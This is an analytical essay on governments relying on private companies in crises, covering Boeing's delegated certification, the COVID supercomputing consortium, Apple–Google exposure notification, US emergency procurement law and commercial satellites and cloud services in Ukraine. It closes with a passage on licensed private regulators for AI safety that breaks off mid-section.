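The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS before the first crash.

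The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) faulted both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

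JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the House report's five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Delegation doesn't explain all of these failings. Boeing's engineers made some of the fatal assumptions in good faith, and an FAA engineer could have accepted them too. The FAA also made a bad decision even when it had the relevant information. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came before the software was ready.

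### The case for delegation, and the 2020 law

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the staff to do the work itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that taking over all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the agency would struggle to find qualified people, because those who best understand a new aircraft are mostly the ones designing it. Much of the work is also routine, and delegating tasks such as confirming that seats meet the fire rules gives FAA engineers more time to examine flight controls. American airlines had built an excellent safety record under the system. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should keep and improve it.

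These are good reasons to delegate routine checks, but they are much weaker for a system like MCAS, which was new, could move the aircraft without the pilot's command, and depended on a guess about how pilots would behave.

Congress largely accepted that distinction. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but barred the FAA from delegating the certification of critical design features until it had reviewed the assumptions about human behavior behind them. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The law also empowered the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer selects for its unit, guaranteed those employees direct contact with the agency, and created penalties for managers who interfere with their work.

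In terms of the inequality, the law raised the chance that the FAA would discover a hidden problem and tried to reduce what a checker would lose by reporting one, but it did not change who pays the checkers. An expert panel set up by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit to protect the employees in it, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

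## 2020: Shared supercomputers and emergency agreements in the pandemic

In March 2020, IBM and three parts of the US government set up a shared pool of supercomputers for COVID-19 research in about a week. Public bodies already owned many of the biggest machines, but until then biologists had no quick way to get time on them or on companies' cloud servers.

### A consortium without contracts

*The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account of the consortium and was written by people who ran it. According to the paper, IBM began discussing the idea on March 11 and 12, and its research director, Dario Gil, took it to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on March 17. He used his existing connections there, according to the trade publication DCD. The office brought in the Department of Energy, which ran the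 world's two most powerful supercomputers, and the National Science Foundation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were among the other founding members, and President Trump announced the consortium on March 22.

The members accepted a short statement of intent rather than signing formal legal agreements. They would provide computing and expertise free to COVID-19 researchers, at their own risk and without liability to one another, and would not try to restrict one another. Officials could not have forced a company to stay. Gil chaired the executive board, and an Energy Department official was its executive director. In late 2021, companies held five of the board's ten seats.

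Researchers applied through a National Science Foundation system that already handled nearly 2,000 requests a year. Scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit, technical feasibility, need for a supercomputer and required computing time, and on the team's experience. A second committee, representing the machines' owners, matched the approved proposals to machines. Each machine's owner then ran its own approval process, which usually took a day or two. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *University of Virginia Simulating COVID-19 Interventions on Bridges* describes reviewers meeting daily at 11 a.m., with machines allocated that afternoon and available as early as the next morning.

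The first proposal arrived on March 24 and the first project started on March 26. Researchers had submitted 50 proposals by April 15, and a DOE Office of Science (2021) timeline records 50 active projects by May 15.

The consortium's capacity grew from 330 petaflops (330 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second) in March to 600 by November, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *COVID-19 HPC Consortium shifts focus to the next six months* (2020). Brase and colleagues count 43 members and more than 115 projects, while the consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists 42 members and 114 projects.

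Nearly half of this capacity came from two publicly funded machines. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 200 petaflops, and Japan offered about 89 petaflops of its unfinished Fugaku. IBM's research cluster had 2.8, although companies also gave cloud servers, software and engineers' time, which petaflops do not measure well. These figures also do not show how much of the machines' available time went to COVID-19. The consortium never had a common accounting system, so its leaders lacked good data on use, and it is hard to say how much each company gave.

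### What the computing achieved

By the end of 2021 the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A University of Tennessee team, using Summit and Google's cloud, identified three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious in experiments. A Duke University group used Microsoft's cloud to model air flow through a ventilator shared by patients with different lungs, and submitted the design to the Food and Drug Administration for emergency authorization.

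Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects on patient care, which could have saved lives soonest, did less well than basic science projects. The patient-care teams had less experience with supercomputers, could not easily get patient data and had weak links to hospitals. The consortium was able to start within a week because it did without contracts. But without an agreement on intellectual property, it supported only work that researchers could publish, which probably put off companies developing treatments.

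This is a frank assessment for an organization's leaders to publish, but it does not show what researchers would have done without the consortium. Some already had access to large machines. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper by computing researchers, praises the consortium but calls clean, current data even more fundamental than computing power. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) acknowledges that diverting machines to pandemic work delayed other research and burdened the staff.

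### The reserve that stayed a pilot

The council's report, which the White House published in October 2021, proposed replacing the pandemic arrangement with a permanent computing reserve. It would resemble the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for use in a crisis. Companies, universities and agencies would agree on terms in advance, including possible reimbursement. A program office would run at least one exercise a year, and a separate federal body would approve activating the reserve.

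The office would cost $2 million a year and its software platform another $2 million. The larger expense was spare capacity, which the report put at 20 percent of an agency's investment in computing. An agency that spent $100 million a year would need another $20 million. The extra machines would do ordinary work between emergencies, but in a crisis their owners would have to give up a much larger share of their systems.

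The consortium stopped taking requests in May 2022, before any reserve was ready to replace it. In August 2024 a federally funded research center brought together 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how a reserve would handle a natural gas spill and a volcanic eruption. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, describe the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The participants had not settled how severe an emergency should be before the reserve is activated, or whether it should help run the response as well as support research.

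They thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly. Getting legal permission to share resources could take months, even in a crisis, and might require legislation or an executive order. The exercise included no companies, and it led to a recommendation to invite them to later ones.

In early 2026 NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, still described only a pilot office. Its members included the Defense and Energy departments, but not the emergency management agency FEMA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or any company. The latest activity listed was a March 2025 workshop on tools for making decisions in a crisis. The SCI Institute at the University of Utah, which published the workshop's plans, noted that data-sharing agreements were outside the workshop's scope, although access to data had been one of the consortium's main problems.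 More than four years after the blueprint, the United States apparently still had no computing reserve it could activate.

### Apple and Google set the terms

Many health authorities wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone infected. They had less choice about this form of private help, because Apple and Google made the operating systems on nearly all smartphones. In April 2020 the two companies announced a joint exposure notification system, which they released in May.

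A phone using the system broadcasts a random-looking code by Bluetooth and changes it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones store the codes they receive. If the phone's owner tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phone uploads to a server the keys that generated its recent codes. Other phones download those keys, regenerate the codes and check for matches. If a phone finds a match, it uses the signal's strength and duration to estimate whether the exposure warrants warning its owner. The health authority can adjust that calculation, but its server never receives a record of who met whom.

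The companies let only public health authorities build apps with the system. The apps could not collect location data, and authorities could not make people use them. An authority could build an app outside the system, but iPhones restricted the app's use of Bluetooth when it was not open on the screen.

Britain and France wanted a central server to do the matching, which could help officials spot outbreaks and refine the warnings. France asked Apple to relax the Bluetooth restriction, but Apple did not. In a British trial, the government's app detected about 75 percent of nearby Android phones but only 4 percent of iPhones. Britain gave up the central-server design in June 2020 and adopted the Apple–Google system. France launched its own app, which had about 1.9 million downloads and sent 14 warnings in its first three weeks.

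Missing so many phones was especially damaging because a warning needs a working app on both sides of an encounter. If a share *u* of people use the app and they mix at random, it covers

covered encounters = u × u

At 28 percent use, only about 8 percent of encounters are between two users, and doubling use would quadruple that share. The real share would be higher if users mostly mixed with other users.

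The first argument for the companies' terms is that a central list of contacts could reveal a journalist's sources or who attended a protest. Governments may also find new uses for such data. Singapore had said it would use its contact-tracing data only against the virus, but in January 2021 it acknowledged that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Apple and Google also sell to people under many kinds of government, and an exception for France would have made it harder to refuse a more repressive government.

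The private design could also work reasonably well. Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which about 28 percent of people used, had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases by the end of 2020. They did not compare it with a working centralized app, so their study does not show which design would have prevented more cases.

Critics objected that two companies had made a political decision. Britain and France had elected governments, privacy laws and courts to decide how much information to trade for better tracing. In April 2021 Apple and Google blocked an update to the English and Welsh app because it would have asked infected users to share a list of places they had visited, which the companies' rules did not allow even with users' consent.

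Privacy is a stronger argument for the design than for letting two companies make the final decisions. No public body had approved their rules, and health authorities had no way to appeal. SpaceX later had similar leverage in Ukraine, where the government depended on Starlink. The privacy promises also needed checking. In 2021 the research firm AppCensus found that Android phones had been writing the codes to system logs that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google had to fix the flaw.

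### Can the US government accept free help?

The Antideficiency Act, which stops federal agencies from spending money Congress has not provided, also bars them from accepting "voluntary services". The ban dates from 1884, when agencies were letting people work without pay and then asking Congress to compensate them. It prevents officials from accepting unpaid work that lawmakers would later feel obliged to pay for.

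The Act makes an exception for emergencies involving the safety of human life or the protection of property. In 1990 Congress narrowed the exception to exclude ongoing, regular government functions unless suspending them would imminently threaten life or property. An agency could probably accept urgent help to keep a hospital's computers running during an attack, but it could not use the exception to staff a routine research program for years.

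Government lawyers also distinguish voluntary services from gratuitous ones, which the ban generally does not cover. A service is gratuitous if the company agrees in writing, before it starts, never to ask for payment. The computing consortium probably raised little difficulty because its members said at the outset that their help was free, and they gave it mainly to researchers rather than to an agency.

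An official should get the waiver before the work begins. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, which may make a cautious official slow to accept an informal offer even when the exception covers it. The waiver settles only payment, so an agency still needs terms on who may see its data, who is liable for mistakes and when the company may leave.

### Orders and their limits

A government that can pay for a company's goods may still need a way to get them before other customers. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and give them priority. The company still gets paid, and the Act protects it from liability to customers whose orders are late because it complied.

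In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used this power to give General Motors a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators. GM had already started work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker. The order gave the government priority over other buyers, but the two companies still had to find parts and train workers. GM finished around the end of August, and it is hard to know how much later it would have finished without the order.

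The Act originally also included powers to requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A priority order can therefore put the government ahead of a company's other customers, but it does not let officials take over the company's factory.

### Agreements between competitors

Some shortages require companies to work together. If five distributors know which hospitals have run out of masks, they can avoid all sending supplies to the same city. But competitors who share such information or divide up customers may break antitrust law, which would also limit coordination among AI companies.

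Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers them protection if they cooperate under a government-supervised voluntary agreement. The main steps are as follows:

1. A designated official finds a threat to national defense or preparedness and consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission.
2. The official invites companies and other interested people to help draft an agreement, with public notice of the meetings.
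3. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. Companies that join carry it out under government supervision and keep records that antitrust officials can inspect.

A participant that is later sued can raise the agreement as a defense if it shows that it acted to carry out the agreement and stayed within its terms. The defense fails if the participant acted in order to break antitrust law. The agreement does not provide immunity, so the company may still have to defend itself in court. A company that acts only on an informal request from an official does not have this defense.

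### One agreement, from proposal to expiry

On May 12, 2020, FEMA announced a meeting to develop an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies in a pandemic. It held the meeting on May 21, and the agreement took effect on August 17. That was 97 days after the announcement and more than five months after the president declared a national emergency.

The agreement allowed manufacturers, distributors and others to share information and coordinate supplies, but only under more detailed plans of action. FEMA set up the first plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, in December. It added four more in 2021, covering test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases.

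The worst shortages of protective equipment came in the spring of 2020, long before the first plan. During that period, the Justice Department used a quicker but weaker remedy. On April 4 it told five medical distributors that it did not intend to challenge their cooperation with FEMA. This gave the distributors some reassurance, but others could still sue them.

The computing consortium had started much faster, but its task was easier because lending computers to scientists carries little risk of price-fixing. Distributors who decide together where scarce masks go could easily harm hospitals or smaller competitors. The public notice and the attorney general's review justified some delay, but not five months in an emergency. Officials could have drafted most of the agreement before the pandemic.

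The law limited the agreement to five years unless officials renewed it, so it was due to expire on August 17, 2025, more than two years after the federal public health emergency ended.

### The Act in late 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. After they lapsed in 2025, Congress restored them in November, but only until January 30, 2026. A defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the powers for another five years.

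The Act appears to have survived the September deadline. On October 22 President Trump used it to allow financial incentives for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Those incentives depend on powers that were due to expire, so the administration evidently believed they were still in force. The stopgap spending law he signed on September 2 likely extended them. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that the law extended various expiring authorities until December 11, but does not name the Defense Production Act among them. If the law did extend the Act, Congress had to act again by December 11 to prevent another lapse.

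The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708, by its US Code citation, among four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the act. Officials could therefore still sponsor an agreement between willing companies even if the authority to issue priority orders lapsed.

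## 2022–2026: Private satellites and cloud services in Ukraine

Ukraine came to depend much more heavily on private firms after Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. SpaceX kept Ukraine's army and ministries online, Amazon and Microsoft stored its state records abroad, and satellite companies sold images of the battlefield. Losing one of these services at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, whereas a company leaving the pandemic computing consortium would have slowed some research.

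### Starlink starts before anyone agrees who pays

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects to the internet through satellites in low orbit. It works where shelling has cut cables and knocked down phone masts, as long as it has power and a clear view of the sky. SpaceX knows roughly where each terminal is and can refuse to connect it, so the company can shut off service to one customer or a whole area.

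Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for Starlink service on February 26, 2022. Musk replied within hours that it was active, and terminals arrived two days later. Ukraine had about 20,000 terminals by October and had received more than 50,000 by 2025.

SpaceX donated some terminals, while the US government and crowdfunding campaigns paid for others, according to Fortune (2022). Citing SpaceX documents obtained by CNN, Tesla North's *SpaceX Asks Pentagon to Take Over Paying for Starlink in Ukraine* (2022) reports that the United States, Poland and other donors had fully or partly paid for about 85 percent of the terminals but had covered only 30 percent of the internet service cost. SpaceX put its own spending at nearly $100 million.

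In July 2022 Ukraine's top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, told Musk that Russian attacks were destroying about 500 Starlink terminals a month. He asked for 6,200 more, plus 500 a month to replace losses. SpaceX told him to ask the Pentagon, and on September 8 it wrote to the Pentagon to say that it could not fund the service indefinitely and to ask the military to take over. It estimated the cost at $124 million for the rest of 2022 and almost $380 million a year, as Engadget's *SpaceX says it needs US government help funding Starlink satellite internet* reports.

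For 20,000 terminals, $380 million a year is about $1,600 per terminal per month. SpaceX also said its fastest service cost $4,500 a month, which would come to more than $1 billion a year for the same terminals. These are all the company's own figures, and its prices may be quite different from its costs.

After CNN published the story in October, Musk said SpaceX would keep funding the service anyway. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine. It kept the terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX may limit the service or how much notice it would have to give.

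### Disputed coverage near Crimea and in Kherson

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Starlink did not work near Crimea, and Musk has acknowledged refusing an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on there. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to cut the coverage, but he corrected this after Musk said it had never been on.

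Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions on Crimea barred SpaceX from offering service there without government approval. If the sanctions did apply, the final decision was the US government's, but his first explanation suggests that he would have refused anyway.

The claim about Kherson is more serious because it concerns coverage that Ukrainian troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive (Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). Employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine's account of the investigation. The sources said that Musk feared Russia would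 respond with nuclear weapons, and that the shutdown kept Ukrainian forces from encircling Russian troops (Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*). SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate (Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*).

The loss of service is better established than the order to cut it, because Ukrainian officials complained of outages along the front in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX limited coverage in Russian-held areas, so troops advancing into one could have lost their connection without any new decision. Three sources agree that there was an order, which is fairly good evidence, but only SpaceX has the records that could settle the question.

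SpaceX publicly admitted to one restriction. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control attack drones, a use she said it had never intended. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic also concerned a supplier's limits on military use.

The US government was another possible threat to Ukraine's Starlink service. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting it off while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. In March he wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and then that he would never do so.

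### SpaceX checks who is using the service

Russian troops also used Starlink, although SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), terminals came in through third countries and were registered to front men. By the end of 2025, Russian forces were attaching them to drones that could hit targets up to 80 kilometers behind the front. Distant operators could steer these drones in real time, and Ukrainian jamming did little to stop them.

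Ukraine's government responded in early 2026 with a whitelist of terminals allowed to connect in the country. *Countering russian drones*, a guide from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how owners registered them. Military communications officers entered terminal numbers in an army system, businesses applied through a government website from February 3, and civilians took identity documents to a public service center. Anyone with more than one terminal had to bring them all. Approved terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly, so a registered terminal would not work on a fast drone.

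Ukraine decided which users qualified, and SpaceX checked every terminal that tried to connect against the approved list. SpaceX was verifying its own users at the request of a government that had no technical means to do so itself. Officials could easily test whether a given terminal worked, but they relied on SpaceX to apply the list correctly everywhere else. SpaceX added terminals in batches, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told applicants to allow up to 48 hours.

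Russian troops reported mass Starlink disruptions on February 5. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) quotes a source in Ukraine's General Staff who said Russian attacks had declined in some areas. The source had an interest in reporting a decline, and a few days is too short to separate the effect of the disruptions from ordinary changes in the fighting. The disruptions are more certain, since Russian troops complained of them too.

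The block also cut off Ukrainian units that had not registered in time. Delaying enforcement of any such list until officials finish registering their own side would reduce these mistakes, but it risks leaving enemy terminals connected in the meantime. Drones also have other ways to connect. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) points out that they can use ordinary mobile networks with stolen SIM cards.

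### Moving the state's data abroad

According to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022), the Ukrainian government ran entirely on servers in its own buildings a week before the invasion. The law barred public bodies from keeping data in the public cloud (computers that a company runs and rents to many customers). On February 17, parliament changed the law, allowing state data to move to data centers elsewhere in Europe.

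The new cloud law also had peacetime aims. Sundries' *President of Ukraine Zelensky signed a law on cloud services* lists cutting spending, reducing corruption in equipment purchases, and attracting big cloud companies. But by then officials expected an attack. Liam Maxwell, who ran Amazon's work with governments, said an attack had looked increasingly likely since January (TechRadar's *Ukraine hails "priceless" help from Amazon Web Services*).

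Amazon's cloud staff met Ukrainian officials on the day of the invasion, and they agreed to use Snowballs, which are rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices. By Amazon's account, the devices reached Kraków, Poland, two days later and Ukraine that night. Engineers copied government data onto them and later loaded it into Amazon's data centers.

Carrying data by hand sounds primitive, but it can be faster than sending it. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes). Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second without interruption, that would take

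10 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

The first delivery was only three Snowballs. Each could hold roughly 80 terabytes, so together they could carry about a fortieth of the total, and most of the data must have gone later or over the network. The data came from 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a remote-learning school and dozens of companies, and included the land registry, which records who owns property that Russia might destroy or seize. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, separately moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of customer data from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days.

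Microsoft says it helped move many of the central government's most important systems to the cloud within ten weeks. An early Russian missile strike hit a government data center, so systems kept on local servers were at risk. Microsoft committed free services, which it valued at $107 million, to 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies.

Both companies sell cloud services and were describing their own work. Fedorov went further than either, telling the Los Angeles Times that Amazon's leaders had made a decision that "saved the Ukrainian government and economy" (*Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022)). He needed Amazon as a supplier and could not easily criticize it. But the basic claim is believable, because data copied to another country would survive a missile strike on a server in Kyiv.

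The move replaced one danger with another, since foreign companies could now refuse access to the data and foreign courts could order them to. There is no sign that Amazon or Microsoft threatened to do this. Updating the legal arrangements took much longer than moving the data. According to Chambers, the invasion prevented cloud providers from completing the registration that Ukrainian law required. The government issued the missing rules in February 2025, including requirements for companies that hold state data and a model contract for public customers (Asters' *New Regulation of Cloud and Data Center Services in Ukraine*).

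### Checking military claims from orbit

Journalists and researchers can check a claim about an attack by matching the buildings and roads in a video to a commercial satellite image, then comparing images of the same place from different days. If the damage is missing on Monday and visible on Wednesday, it happened in between. Commercial images make this possible without access to the site or to secret intelligence.

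Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, at the end of March 2022. Russia claimed that the bodies in the town's streets had appeared only after the troops left. The New York Times compared satellite images from the American company Maxar with videos filmed on the ground and found that shapes matching the bodies had been in the same places since about March 11, when Russian troops held the town. The images showed that Russia's account was false, though they could not show who had killed each person.

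Public satellites can partly replace commercial ones. The sharpest images from the European Union's Copernicus program have pixels 10 meters across, compared with about 30 centimeters for the best commercial images. But Copernicus also has radar satellites, which work through cloud and at night. A collapsed building reflects radar differently from a standing one, so researchers can estimate damage by comparing the signal before and after. This works well for ruined neighborhoods but much less well for a single damaged vehicle. The Economist used the method to check destruction in Ukraine, according to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026).

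### Washington closes Ukraine's accounts

Ukraine's forces also used commercial images to plan operations. They got some of these images free through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, an American government portal that Maxar hosts and that has more than 400,000 users. In March 2025 President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended the country's access to the portal.

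Ukrainian users learned of the suspension from notices that their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request" (Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data*). Maxar said that the US government had made the decision and that the company's other customer programs had not changed. Ukraine could still buy images directly from companies (Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025), but it would have to fund and arrange the purchases itself. Ukraine regained access on March 12, a day after talks between the US and Ukrainian governments (Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*).

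The suspension lasted only about a week, but the United States had shown that it would use access to images as leverage over an ally at war. Maxar could not have kept the accounts open without defying its customer, the U.S. government.

### A company withholds images of another war

Buying directly from a company offers less protection than it seemed to in 2025. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Planet Labs is a Californian company whose more than 200 satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), it delayed new images of the region by four days on March 6, and within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran. On April 4 it began indefinitely withholding images of the area taken since about March 9.

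Planet said the first restrictions were its own decision (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). In April it said it was complying with a US government request to all imaging companies. Vantor, formerly Maxar, told Reuters that nobody had contacted it, though it had its own controls on parts of the region (Shakil (2026), *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*).

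American satellite companies need a federal license, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control. Under rules from 2020, any restriction must cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. A voluntary request does not have to meet that test. The request also came from the companies' main customer, the US government, so they had good reason to comply, much as LTCM's creditors had good reason to accept the New York Fed's invitation.

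The argument for withholding the images was that Iran might use them to target American and allied troops. The fear was reasonable, and Ukraine had made a similar argument in May 2024, when it signed a memorandum with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its own territory. But Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had its own satellite and Chinese suppliers. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued that a two-week delay would have solved the targeting problem, because troops and equipment move. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment.

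Early images had helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school, killing 175 people. The Washington Post later checked satellite images that Iran had released against older Planet images and Copernicus. The Post found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Outsiders could still check claims under the restrictions, but the work was slower and reporters depended partly on pictures from one of the combatants.

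Planet had restored its images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) describes a November New York Times report of new pressure from the Trump administration on satellite companies. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that by December 2, companies were again limiting images of the Middle East at the government's request, and that the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

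### How quickly each service could disappear

| Service | Who could withdraw it | Notice | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | SpaceX, or the US government through sanctions and funding | None in the reported Kherson shutdown; an open-ended warning in the 2022 funding dispute | Other satellite networks, with far fewer terminals |
| Cloud storage | Amazon or Microsoft, or the US government by legal order | Unknown, since nobody has withdrawn it | Another cloud company or Ukraine's own copies, after weeks of work |
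| Images from the US portal | The US government | None apparent | Direct purchase, or images from other allies |
| Images bought directly | The company, sometimes at US request | None; in April 2026 the limits also covered earlier images | Foreign sellers, or Copernicus with less detail |

Starlink left Ukraine most exposed, because troops could lose it in the middle of an operation and had almost nothing to replace it with. This could happen by accident, as on July 24, 2025, when a software failure took down the whole network for about two and a half hours, including at the front. Cloud storage was safer because a government can keep a second copy of its data, as long as officials make the copy before a dispute.

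### Buying a way out

In August 2022, a charity run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula used public donations to buy the use of a radar satellite from ICEYE, a Finnish company. This gave Ukraine's army access to images that the US government could not cut off by closing an account.

Replacing Starlink is harder. Germany has paid for Ukraine to use the French company Eutelsat's satellites, but in April 2025 this service had fewer than 1,000 terminals in the country. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for its own network of about 290 satellites, IRIS², but did not expect full service until around 2030.

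Governments have moved faster on imagery. In 2026 Germany's interior ministry bought dedicated use of high-resolution satellites from Planet, with a data platform on European cloud servers (*Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026)). Planet has also opened a factory in Berlin that it says could build up to 60 satellites a year (*Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026)). The dedicated service gives Germany a stronger claim than an ordinary customer has, and the European servers make it harder for anyone abroad to cut off Germany's access to images it has already received. But Planet is still an American company, and the US government could ask it to withhold new images, as it did in April.

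Common Space, a non-profit co-founded by a former Maxar project manager, wants to launch a satellite for journalists and aid workers that avoids this problem. It plans to base the satellite outside US control and not to depend on any government for money. In May 2026 it still had to find a suitable country and raise the funds.

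## 2019–2026: Licensed private verifiers for AI

Ukraine began looking for alternatives to Starlink only after its army had come to depend on the service. For AI, some researchers and lawmakers want to settle the terms of private help before an emergency. Under their proposals, a government would license private bodies to check AI developers, so that when something went wrong, the government would already know who was qualified, what they could inspect and who would pay them.

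### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out an early version of licensed private verification for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a law professor. They thought that governments were too slow and knew too little to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation didn't make companies accountable enough to the public.

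Under their plan, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company covered by the plan must hire one of these regulators. The regulators write the detailed rules, test the products and compete for clients. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the government can revoke its license.

Clark and Hadfield apply the idea to commercial drones, whose software an attacker might fool with deliberately misleading images. One private regulator could test its clients' drones by staging such attacks, while another could monitor its clients' drones in flight. If the government could count the crashes, it would not need to know which method was better.

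Counting works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. The chances of ten years without a catastrophe are

careful: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

lax: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

If a decade passes without an incident, the government still learns almost nothing about which regulators deserve their licenses. It would have to judge their methods directly, which requires some of the expertise it was trying to get from them.

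The way a government rewards private regulators can also backfire. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. It warns against paying regulators only for the violations they catch. If companies behave well under a strict regulator and cut corners under a weak one, the strict regulator finds no violations and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found.

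In a simplified example with invented numbers, rigorous testing costs a regulator 30 more than weak testing and keeps its client honest. Under weak testing, the client cuts corners, and the regulator catches it only 20 percent of the time.

| What the government pays | Rigorous regulator earns | Weak regulator earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 for catching a violation | −30 | 20 |
| 100 unless it missed a violation | 70 | 20 |

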